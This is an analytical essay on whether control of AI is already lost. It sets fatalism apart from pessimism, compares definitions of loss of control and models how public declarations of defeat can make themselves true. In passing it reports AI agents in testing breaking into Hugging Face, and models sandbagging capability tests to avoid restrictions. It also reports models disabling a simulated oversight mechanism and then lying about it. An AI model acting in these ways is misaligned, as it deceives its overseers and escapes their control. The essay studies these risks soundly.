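# Fatalism about AI: what it costs to declare that control is already lost, and what it costs to deny it

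## What it means to say that control of AI is already lost

Fatalism about artificial intelligence is the belief that nothing anyone does will change how advanced AI turns out for humanity. Pessimism is the weaker belief that a good outcome is unlikely, and a pessimist can still think effort improves the odds. Both usually concern loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). The claim that it is already too late to prevent this is more recent.

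Nate Soares, who leads an organisation devoted to stopping AI from wiping out humanity, made a version of the claim that control is already lost in August 2025. "We've run out of time", he told the journalist Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic*. Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) described Soares and others like him as "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism". Eleven months later, days after AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, *Noema* magazine's editor, Nathan Gardels, went further than Soares with the headline *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. By September 2026, after warnings from people inside the leading companies, The Straits Times was asking general readers *Are we losing control of AI?*

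*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published between those two statements, was more measured. Drawing on the guidance of more than 100 experts, it found that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". A system would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures, in combination and in the real world. Models had done some of this in laboratories, usually clumsily. The report's evidence stops before December 2025, so it cannot settle an argument about July 2026. But much of the apparent conflict arises because "too late" and "control" can each mean several things.

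### Four claims inside "too late"

Someone who says that it is too late may be making any of these claims:

- Pessimism: a good outcome is unlikely.
- Failed prevention: the effort to stop control from slipping has not worked, or cannot now work in time, but people can still limit the damage.
- Recoverable loss: AI systems are already outside human control, and people could get it back, perhaps at great expense.
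- Fatalism: nothing anyone does matters.

Pessimism is the belief that a good outcome is unlikely, while fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does can change the odds. A researcher who gives humanity a 10% chance, and thinks that hard work could make it 15%, is deeply pessimistic but has a strong reason to keep working. A person who is sure that AI will go well whatever anyone does is an optimistic fatalist. Of the four claims, only fatalism is a reason to stop trying, so it matters a great deal who is actually making it.

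Soares said that time had run out to implement sufficient technological safeguards, because the industry is moving too fast, but he did not say that control was already lost. He told Wong that he now puts "awareness raising" well ahead of research, and the book he was about to publish with Eliezer Yudkowsky has a conditional title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* gives its thesis in the same form, as near-certain extinction *if* we stay on the present path. A month after the Atlantic article, in an NPR story that Michigan Public (2025) carried, Soares's message was that time "is running out" to stop a superhuman AI, which suggests he thinks some time remains.

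Soares is a pessimist who thinks that one kind of prevention has failed but that another, halting development, has not. He does not hold the consoling half of the failed-prevention claim either. He said of the companies' current safety measures that it is silly to talk about seat belts when you are driving toward a cliff. Wong's phrase "a sort of fatalism" is loose, because Soares is at most a fatalist about those measures and still wants development halted.

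Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, says in the same article that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over" and that AI companies "still have no plan". He is warning about a possible future loss of control. A year later, in an article that Brian Holmes (2026) reposted to the nettime mailing list, his colleague Anthony Aguirre said that AI had already passed a threshold, by which he meant the level of capability at which the lack of reliable methods for controlling it "now really matters". One can agree with Aguirre without holding any of the four claims.

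The *Noema* essay is harder to place because Gardels and Russell say different things in it. Gardels built it around a podcast interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and he presents Russell as believing that AI has crossed the threshold that scientists long feared. Russell is more careful in the passages Gardels quotes. He describes a "loss-of-control transition", after which "we no longer have a say in what happens", and an earlier transition that is much harder to perceive, when the time left before systems reach the loss-of-control level becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He says most of the people he talks to think we have passed the earlier transition.

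Russell's earlier transition is the moment when the time left becomes shorter than the time a solution needs. This is a bad position, but slower development would lengthen the time left, and more research would shorten the time needed. Russell reports that people at the companies say they are "not really even working on it", which suggests that the time needed could become much shorter if they did. He also thinks that humans might "coexist indefinitely and even flourish" with systems designed for safety from the start. The view he reports is therefore closest to pessimism, with a forecast that prevention will fail at the present pace. It is also a kind of hearsay, because it rests on one well-placed researcher's impression of his acquaintances' opinions.

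Gardels's position is nearer to recoverable loss. His subtitle is "Waiting for a disaster to save us", and he ends by hoping that something less than a disaster will be enough, so he plainly thinks there is something left to save. The bleakest view in the essay comes from an unnamed chief executive, who told Russell that governments will not step in until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that such a disaster is the best case. This is a pure case of failed prevention, in which the first catastrophe happens and the response to it averts a larger one.

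None of these speakers makes the fatalist claim. The closest statement to it came from a blogger who reposted Wong's article and wrote underneath it, "we're all screwed", and a few lines later, "We can't help ourselves". The blogger gave human nature as the reason and didn't mention safeguards running late. One blogger's reaction proves nothing about audiences in general, but it shows how easily a reader can turn a conditional warning into an unconditional verdict.

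### What counts as losing control

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can regain it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reserved the term for scenarios with "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues widened it to scenarios where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", although the executive summary keeps the older wording. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which does not require the loss to be permanent. In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used a similar definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, where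 loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

Suppose a company's agents escape from a test environment on Friday and engineers shut them down on Monday without much trouble. Under the European and UN wordings, the company lost control over the weekend, but under either Safety Report wording it did not. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether "control has been lost". The *Noema* headline can't be defended by choosing a looser definition, since having no "say in what happens" is about as strict a test as anyone proposes. The word "entered" does soften the headline, because Russell says that these transitions are not sharp, and entering one is different from completing it.

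In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed competing definitions of loss of control and gave up on finding a consensus. They instead sorted scenarios into degrees by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control is great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

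The strict category combines permanence with catastrophe, but a loss of control can be permanent without being catastrophic. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control of some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), whose framework rests on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", also allows that a permanent loss might leave humanity marginalised but alive. It therefore helps to have a separate term for permanence, and "the point of no return" here means the moment after which no available human action can restore control, whether or not harm is yet visible. Russell's earlier transition is not a point of no return, because people can still act on both L and S.

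Loss of control can be partial, where some AI systems, or some domains such as finance or computer networks, escape oversight while others remain under it. It can also happen without a machine seizing anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts people passively ceding control as well as systems actively undermining it, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

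Two more terms divide the work to be done. Prevention is work to stop control from being lost at all. Mitigation is work to limit the damage, or regain control, once oversight has partly failed. (Climate writers use "mitigation" for cutting emissions, which in this vocabulary would be prevention.)

### Two ways of being wrong

A person who must decide whether to declare defeat can go wrong in either direction.

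| | Control can still be kept or regained | Prevention has failed |
|---|---|---|
| People declare defeat | Error: they drop work that could have kept or restored control | They are right about prevention and can turn to mitigation |
| People deny defeat | They are right to carry on | Error: they keep guarding what has already gone, and start late on mitigation |

The columns overlap when the loss of control is partial, meaning that prevention has failed for some systems but people still control the rest and may be able to recover the ones they lost. This confuses the argument, because some people declare that it is all over while others insist that nothing serious has happened. Both are wrong, but each side can point to real evidence against the other. In the top right cell, declaring defeat is useful only if "defeat" means that prevention has failed. A fatalist in that cell is right about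 prevention but gives up on mitigation too.

When people give up on control of AI too early, they stop doing the work needed to keep it. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind recently said that they would stop if everyone else did, which Russell reads as a signal for governments to step in. A government that believes control is already lost has no reason to respond. The mistake is also hard to discover, because nobody learns whether control could be recovered unless someone tries. If a declaration that control is lost is publicly shown to be false, later warnings become less credible. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control could teach people to treat the whole subject as speculation.

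The main harm of denial is delay. Bengio and colleagues judge that managing a loss of control could require substantial advance preparation, and Stix and colleagues recommend, among other measures, wide-reaching emergency response plans that are easy to enact. People are unlikely to write such plans if they won't admit that prevention can fail, or to use them if they won't admit that it *has* failed. Meanwhile, they may keep giving the AI systems access to infrastructure and permission to act, as if oversight still worked. A loss of control that could have been contained at first could become permanent during the delay.

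Denying that control has been lost does the most harm when the loss is partial and a quick response would make a difference. If the loss is irreversible and extinction will follow, mitigation cannot help, so denial makes very little difference.

### Why nobody can wait to find out

Several things make it hard to establish which column of the table we are in before choosing a row.

Safety tests of AI models are unreliable. Models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions on their deployment. Reassuring results are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be. Alarming results also need careful interpretation. When models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done, researchers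 had told them to reach their goal "at all costs". Verma (2026) argues more broadly in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

Experts disagree about the odds, and about basic matters such as what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, told Wong that the idea of self-improving models becoming conscious does not fit how these systems operate, and that a model in a hospital or a school is dangerous because of its shortcomings. Forecasts also change. "AI 2027", a widely read scenario from April 2025, has AI becoming all-powerful by 2027, but two of its researchers had already pushed back their dates when Wong spoke to them that summer.

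Russell's earlier transition is even harder to measure, because to know whether L is smaller than S, we would have to know how long an unsolved research problem will take to solve.

By definition, the point of no return may pass before any harm is visible. Proof that it had passed would come too late to help restore control, and until then people can at best estimate a probability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took this position after studying the Hugging Face incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

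Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Their dilemma is about when to start, but the same difficulty applies to the table's question of when, if ever, to give up. Waiting for the evidence is itself a provisional decision, because researchers and officials keep dividing their time and budgets between prevention and mitigation in the meantime. In a February 2026 interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that "we can't be in total denial about those risks" and that the growing evidence made him more optimistic about countries working together, since he expects the bad news to push them to do so.

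## Theory: when a declaration of defeat makes itself true

Bengio expects bad news about AI to push countries into working together, but the same news could also convince people that there is no point in trying. Which happens depends on how people's beliefs affect their effort and how much their effort affects the outcome. Philosophers were arguing about part of this problem more than two thousand years ago.

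### The Idle Argument

The Idle Argument is an ancient case for doing nothing, so named because anyone who accepted it would never act. Cicero's *De Fato* (On Fate), in H. Rackham's 1942 translation, gives the example of a sick man. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, he won't either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero adds that the argument also works without the word "fate", as long as "you will recover" has always been true or always been false.

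The same argument about AI would be that humanity will either keep control or lose it, so safety work is pointless either way. This supports complacency as much as despair, because it includes the case where humanity keeps control, just as the original includes the patient who recovers.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the conclusion that action is pointless. Some facts, he said, are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other events are fated together with the things they require. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must also sleep with a woman, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. Similarly, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover.

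The error in the Idle Argument is the step from "you will recover" to "you would recover even without a doctor". In the same way, a true prediction that people will lose control of AI would not show that they would have lost it however hard they worked, since giving up might be what causes the loss.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, rejected Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power, including the decision to call the doctor. This is a serious objection to Stoic fate, but someone choosing whether to work on AI safety doesn't have to resolve it. She has to choose anyway, and Chrysippus is right that her choice may be one of the causes of the outcome.

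Chrysippus's argument doesn't settle whether the outcome for control of AI is fixed whatever people do, like the date of Socrates's death, or depends on what they do, as Milo's wrestling match depends on his having an opponent. His example of the patient also involves one person reasoning about his own illness, whereas a public declaration of defeat reaches many people at once, and the result may depend on what all of them do.

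### Merton's bank run

The sociologist Robert Merton described how a public belief can make itself true. His example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten other depositors, and the withdrawals make the bank insolvent. The bank is fictitious, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, points out, but Merton was describing what had happened to hundreds of real banks.

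Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. The definition must be false at the start, as it was in Millingville, where the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. A declaration that control of AI is lost can therefore be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense only if control could still have been kept at the time.

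His example of war is closer to the AI case. Two governments come to believe that war between them is "inevitable", each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the resulting stockpiles help cause the war. Whoever predicted it will then cite events as proof that they were right all along.

Merton offered a way, in one case, to tell a self-fulfilling prophecy from an ordinary correct prediction. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. The exclusion left many of those workers with little work other than strikebreaking, which seemed to confirm the charge. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, strikebreaking among them virtually disappeared, and Merton concluded that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking. His test works only if people somewhere have dropped the belief, so that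 the results can be observed. If people everywhere gave up on controlling AI, there might be no such case to observe.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Economists had worried about the opposite problem, that a public forecast might make itself false. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), which proved that, under certain conditions, a forecaster can find a price prediction that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. Herbert Simon proved the same for election forecasts that year.

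Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. The published forecast ŷ and the outcome y are both between 0 and 1. A reaction function R gives the outcome that each forecast leads to, so y = R(ŷ), and a forecast is correct when ŷ = R(ŷ). On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, R is a curve, and a forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. If the curve runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, it must meet that diagonal somewhere, so at least one correct forecast exists.

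*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two formulas for R that can quantify this. Suppose an effort to keep control of AI has a 30% chance of success if nobody publishes a forecast, and a respected researcher then announces that the chance is 5%.

- Under "drift", the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. With a weight of 0.4 on the forecast, it becomes 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.
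- Under "reversion", an extreme forecast pushes the true chance towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The strength of the push is 4 × (0.05 − 0.5)² = 0.81, so the chance becomes 0.81 × 50% + 0.19 × 30%, or about 46%.

The same announcement makes success less likely under drift and more likely under reversion, and it is wrong in both cases. A correct forecast still exists in each case. It is 30% under drift, which is the chance of success without any forecast, and about 32% under reversion, because forecasting 32% raises the chance from 30% to about 32%.

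The proof needs the curve to have no breaks. In *In short*, a letter to a newspaper, the astronomer John Barrow (1998) objected that the theorem Simon used therefore cannot apply to discrete things such as human choices. He is right about some cases. Suppose that people work hard on a problem only when forecasters put the chance of success below 50%, and that the chance is 80% if they work hard and 20% if they don't. Any forecast below 50% then leads to an 80% chance of success, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to a 20% chance, so no forecast is correct. The difficulty shrinks if people have different thresholds, because total effort then falls gradually as the forecast rises.

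Another limit is that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, as Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events*. Where one does exist, the forecaster still has to find it, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Nobody knows that function for a statement about the future of AI.

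Perdomo (2025) removes some of these difficulties in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He proves that a forecaster can find correct predictions efficiently without knowing the reaction function, even if it has jumps, by learning from the results of earlier predictions. This works for something like heart disease, where the forecaster sees many patients, but humanity may lose control of AI only once, which would leave the forecaster no earlier results to learn from.

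### A project that rewards its members

A correct forecast can also be harmful. Suppose several researchers are each deciding whether to join a shared safety project. If the project succeeds, every member gains something worth 10, perhaps in reputation or in influence over what happens next. Joining means giving up something worth 1 whether or not the project succeeds, and people who stay out gain nothing. A researcher who believes the project will succeed with probability p expects a net gain of 10p − 1 from joining, so she joins if p is above 10%.

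A researcher who puts the chance of success at 30% expects to gain 2 by taking part, so she joins. A well-known figure then announces that it is too late, and the researchers' estimate falls to 5%. Each now expects to lose 0.5 by taking part, so they all leave and the project ends.

Suppose the project has a 30% chance of success if everyone joins and a 2% chance if nobody does, since someone might still stumble on a solution. Either number is then a correct forecast if people believe it, because they join when they hear 30% and stay away when they hear 2%. The speaker who said 5% turns out to be nearly right, because people stayed away. Anyone who said 30% looks foolish, although that forecast would have been right if people had believed it.

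A forecaster who cares about her track record has a reason to prefer the bad outcome. If a contest scores forecasters by squared error, a correct forecast of p has an expected error of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 30% and about 0.02 at 2%, so she scores better by predicting failure and causing it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove more broadly that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. They also show that better scoring rules can make this difference as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions if the forecaster's influence is limited, but not for questions with more than two possible answers.

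The size of the drop in belief matters less than whether it crosses the threshold. An announcement that lowered everyone's belief in success from 30% to 15% would make nobody leave if their thresholds were below 15%. A person's threshold is what they give up by joining, divided by what they stand to gain, so people with more to gain will accept worse odds. But if people become certain that success is impossible, no reward is large enough to keep them.

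### A campaign that benefits everyone

Complacency does no damage to the project if people are more eager to join the surer they are of success. That assumption is unrealistic for AI safety as a whole, because if humanity keeps control of AI, the people who did nothing will benefit as much as the people who did the work.

In a simple example, a campaign for a halt to dangerous development needs 61 of the 101 people who could join. If it succeeds, everyone benefits, including those who didn't join. For someone who cares only about the result, joining is worthwhile only if it might decide that result, and it does so only when exactly 60 of the other 100 join. If each of them joins independently with probability p, the chance of this is C(100, 60) × p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰, where C(100, 60) is the number of ways to choose 60 people from 100.

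| Probability that each of the others joins | Chance that one more person is decisive |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 4 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | 8.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | about 2 in a quadrillion |

At 0.3 the others will almost certainly fall short by dozens of people, and at 0.9 they will almost certainly succeed without her. Her joining makes no difference in either case, so despair and complacency both remove her reason to join. At 0.6 the outcome is in doubt, and her joining raises the campaign's chance of success from about 46% to about 54%.

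Suppose success is worth 100 to each person and the effort of joining is a loss of 1. Joining is then worthwhile only if a person has more than a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, so she must expect between about 50% and 70% of the others to join. If people expect a turnout of less than half, they drop out and the campaign collapses. If they expect more than 70%, some leave the work to the others. The campaign can settle at zero turnout or at about 70%, where it succeeds about 98% of the time, and a public forecast of either turnout would be correct.

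Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it. In his model, trackers and hermits are different people, but a supporter of this campaign is a tracker when she expects too few others to join and a hermit when she expects more than enough.

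The figures in the table are extreme because they assume that she knows p exactly. Suppose instead that she has no idea what the others will do and thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her chance of being decisive, which requires exactly 60 of them to join, is then 1 in 101, or about 1%. If she is sure that p is 0.3, that chance is more than 20 million times smaller. A confident announcement that everyone is giving up can therefore do far more damage than an uncertain one, even if both speakers expect the same average turnout.

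If people acted only when they expected to be decisive, large campaigns would hardly exist. Palacio-Vera's actors ignore their own effect on the total and respond to guilt, shame and social norms. Some cooperate whatever they expect others to do, so announcements about turnout don't affect them. An effort that relies on such people is much harder to end by declaring defeat than either of these examples.

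### What an announcement needs in order to work

A declaration of defeat makes itself true when people believe the speaker, their belief changes how much effort they make, and that change in effort changes the outcome. If any of these steps is missing, the declaration has no effect on the outcome.

If the project's members doubt the speaker and give the announced 5% the same weight as their old belief of 30%, their new belief is 17.5%, which is above the threshold, so they all stay. But Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone is a tracker, a forecaster needs only to be fully believed to make a correct public prediction, even where a correct private one is impossible.

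The strength of the other two links decides whether a fall in belief corrects itself. Suppose an announcement lowers people's belief in success from 30% to 20%, and each point of lost belief lowers the true chance by 0.4 of a point. The true chance is then 26%. People who notice they were too gloomy revise their belief to 26%, which raises the true chance to 28.4%, and belief gradually returns towards 30%. But if each point of lost belief lowers the true chance by 1.2 points, the true chance falls to 18%. People who follow the evidence then lower their belief to 18%, which lowers the true chance to 15.6%, and so on. *Asymmetric information and rationalizability* (Desgranges and Gauthier, 2012) studies a model of this kind and finds that rational people can reach only one outcome if the sensitivity of outcomes to beliefs is below one and everybody knows it is. If most people know the sensitivity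 but the rest think it might be above one, several outcomes become possible.

The announcement defeats itself when the middle link runs the other way and bad news makes people work harder. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", because the prediction changes behaviour and so stops itself from coming true. In the campaign, this happens when people start out complacent. If each supporter expects 90% of the others to join, nobody has a reason to join. A warning that only 60% will join raises each person's chance of being decisive from practically nothing to 8%. The warning would also help if they had expected 70%, when that chance was 0.8%. Bad news would make them quit only if it led them to expect less than about half to join.

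But bad news can work like this only if people think they can still do something. Someone who fully believes that nothing anyone does will matter has no reason to try harder, so a fatalist declaration can make itself false only if its listeners reject at least part of it. A conditional warning, such as Russell's that safety research is falling behind at the present pace, leaves listeners something to do.

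If the obstacle is technical, a declaration of defeat does not make itself true. Merton's example was Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. Suppose that the safety project has a 2% chance of success whether or not anyone joins, because no known method works and more people would not find one. An announcement of 2% is then true. Everyone leaves the project, but its chance of success stays the same, and each researcher saves one unit of effort that she could put into preparing for a partial loss of control.

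An abandoned project that never had a chance looks the same from outside as one that failed because everyone left. The future of AI is probably a mixture of the two. Some technical problems may be impossible to solve in the time left, but companies and governments decide how much time that is. Even the technical part may depend partly on what people say, since developers train AI models on text that includes predictions about AI.

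### Why it matters that the statement is public

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. A pessimist who keeps her opinion to herself may still drop out, but then the project loses only one person. A public statement reaches many people and also changes what each of them expects the others to do.

This second effect can be larger than the first. The researchers in the earlier example believe that their project has a 30% chance of success if everyone joins. If one of them privately learns of a technical setback that cuts this to 15%, she still expects her colleagues to stay, and 15% is above her threshold of 10%, so she stays too. They would all stay if each learned of the setback privately and assumed that the others hadn't.

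Now suppose someone announces the same setback on a stage. She knows that her colleagues have heard it, that they know she has heard it, and that any of them may be about to leave. If she thinks there is only a one in four chance that they will all stay, and that the project's chance of success is otherwise 2%, her estimate of success falls to ¼ × 15% + ¾ × 2%, or about 5%. She leaves, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way. Most of the damage came from each person's doubts about whether the others would stay. The technical news alone would not have ended the project.

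The same thing happens at Millingville's bank. A depositor who knows from the accounts that the bank is sound still has a reason to withdraw her money, because she can see a long queue of others doing so.

Publicity also comes in degrees. In *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, Hüning and Meub (2016) model a population in which everyone has some private information but only a fraction also receives a public signal, and they ask how large that fraction should be. The same sentence may be spoken at a closed workshop or printed as a headline in a national newspaper, but someone who reads the headline has much more reason to think that everybody else has read it too.

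Public statements can weaken the expectation of a race as well as strengthen it. When the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that they would stop if everyone else did, they described themselves as trackers. For two trackers, both stopping and both continuing can be stable outcomes, and a developer who believes that rivals will build the technology anyway has a reason to continue. If a company that privately wants to stop says so publicly, and its rivals believe it, they have less reason to expect a race.

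## Theory: the wager on recovery still being possible

Nobody can yet tell whether the outcome for control of AI is fixed, like the date of Socrates's death, or depends on what people do. The wager on recovery is an argument for carrying on anyway. It has four steps:

1. Either the outcome is already settled or it is still open.
2. If it is settled, effort changes nothing, so people lose nothing by trying.
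3. If it is open, effort may change everything.
4. People should therefore act as if it is open.

The wager divides possible futures by whether effort makes a difference, not by how they end, so it avoids the mistake in the ancient Idle Argument, which it resembles in reverse.

Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning about God in the seventeenth century. He argued that even if God probably doesn't exist, the potential benefits of believing are so vast that it is rational to bet that he does (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pascal's Wager about God*). Several online discussions apply this reasoning to AI. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", wrote that he was justified in acting as if no black hole was heading for Earth, because if one is, "we're pretty screwed anyway". *Not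 the end of all value* describes a dice player who ignores the rolls that lose whatever she does and plays only for the others, though it goes on to criticise this attitude. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* ("EU" means expected utility) credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the thought that trying has huge expected value even if humanity is probably doomed.

Kokotajlo's black hole and the dice player are examples of dominance. One choice dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one, so nobody needs to know the probabilities. Greenblatt's version requires them because it compares the likely gain with what is given up to get it.

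### Three kinds of world

On the expected-value version, effort is worthwhile when

p × d × V > C

where p is the probability that the outcome is open, d is the change that effort makes to the chance of success in open worlds, V is the value at stake and C is the cost of the effort. A "world" here is just one way that things might really be.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that humanity will lose control of AI whatever anyone does, a 30% chance that the outcome is open, and a 10% chance that humanity will keep control whatever anyone does. If the outcome is open, humanity has a 40% chance of keeping control without her group's effort and a 42% chance with it.

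| Kind of world | Probability | Chance of keeping control without the effort | With the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost whatever we do | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Open | 30% | 40% | 42% |
| Safe whatever we do | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | | 22% | 22.6% |

The effort raises the chance of success by 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, percentage points. It is worth making if success is worth more than about 167 times the resources the effort uses. If losing control would kill all eight billion people alive, that increase would save 48 million lives in expectation.

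Now suppose she puts the chance of an open world at only 3%. The same effort then adds 0.06 of a percentage point, a tenth as much, so success must be worth about 1,667 times the cost to justify it. The effort would still save 4.8 million lives in expectation, so even a large one could easily be worthwhile. But a project whose success was worth 1,000 times its cost would no longer be justified, though it would have been at 30%.

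The calculation doesn't depend on how the missing 27 points are divided between lost and safe worlds. Someone who thinks the world is 87% likely to be lost and 10% likely to be safe has the same reason to act as someone who thinks it is 10% likely to be lost and 87% likely to be safe, because both leave 3% for open worlds. For a true fatalist p is zero, so the wager gives her no reason to act, and persuading her would require challenging her certainty.

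### Effort has a cost in lost worlds too

Step 2 of the argument is false as it stands. People who work to prevent a loss of control give up money, careers and time with their families, and in a lost world they get nothing for it. So stopping is better in lost worlds, and in safe ones too, which means that trying does not dominate.

In the first version of the example, there is a 70% chance that the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's effort. In the other 30% of cases, the open worlds, the effort changes the result only 2% of the time. The chance that it makes no difference is 99.4%, and if the chance of an open world is only 3%, it rises to 99.94%. Anyone who accepts the wager should expect to look back on wasted work. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, thought this would put people off working on unlikely scenarios. A danger with a real 1% chance of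 arriving early will usually not arrive early, and in hindsight the chance will seem to have been practically zero.

The wager survives this objection if it relies on expected value instead of dominance, because expected value allows for wasted effort. But the size of the cost, C, then matters, and it depends on what people could have done instead. *Not the end of all value* describes how the fear of losing everything leads people to write off the worlds where AI safety fails, until "the world starts to narrow". C should include this effect on how people live, which matters even in a world that is going to end badly. It should also include the additional good the same people might have done by limiting the damage in a partly lost world, which would be a fourth row in the table.

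### Choosing what to do

Even if the wager succeeds, it supports effort in general but doesn't show which action to take. The d in the formula is specific to each action and can be negative.

Critics of Pascal noticed the same gap. There might be a god who punishes the people who wager for him and rewards those who don't (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Pascal's Wager*). This is far-fetched in theology, but actions often backfire in politics and technology.

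Suppose a drastic plan adds the usual two points in open worlds. But some worlds that look safe whatever people do are safe only if nobody does anything drastic, and the plan has a 1% chance of wrecking a safe world. With 30% open and 10% safe, the plan gains 0.6 of a point and loses 0.1, so it is worth considering. With 3% open and 10% safe, it gains 0.06 and still loses 0.1, so it does more harm than good. The plan gets worse as the situation becomes more desperate, contrary to the common feeling that desperate situations justify desperate measures, because there are fewer open worlds for it to help and just as many safe ones for it to ruin.

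In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) responded to a post by Yudkowsky about how to face near-certain failure. He suggested that people working on AI risk choose their actions as a player does when badly behind in the card game Magic: The Gathering. The player works out which draws, called "outs", would still let her win, and plays as if one of them is coming.

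Ladish's readers objected that card players know what is in the deck. In real life, one wrote, people don't know all their outs, and someone who plays for the ones she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. Another imagined a hundred people doing this without shared leadership, and expected them to work "at cross-purposes". Ladish had already written that the idea doesn't justify bad plans, that crazy or violent ones are very unlikely to work, and that people might spend most of their time searching for outs. A reader replied that if the advice amounts to learning more about the game, the metaphor should be dropped.

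Ladish thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He mentioned a leading researcher who had lost motivation after constantly hearing that every plan would fail. The critic who had warned about unnoticed outs largely agreed, and expected the post to do most readers good. But he pointed out that doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few people who draw the wrong lesson could outweigh many who draw the right one.

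The critic's point is a strong reason to avoid drastic and irreversible actions. It is a much weaker objection to ordinary work such as safety research, which can waste effort but is less likely to do serious damage if the world was already safe.

### Pascal's mugger

If V is large enough, p × d × V can exceed any cost, however small p is. Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a story, which Dylan Balfour retells in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. An unarmed mugger promises Pascal an astronomically large reward in return for his wallet. Pascal hardly believes him, but hands it over because he maximises expected utility and the promised reward is so large. In Balfour's own version, the mugger robs a descendant of Pascal's using research on existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin) and humanity's long-term potential.

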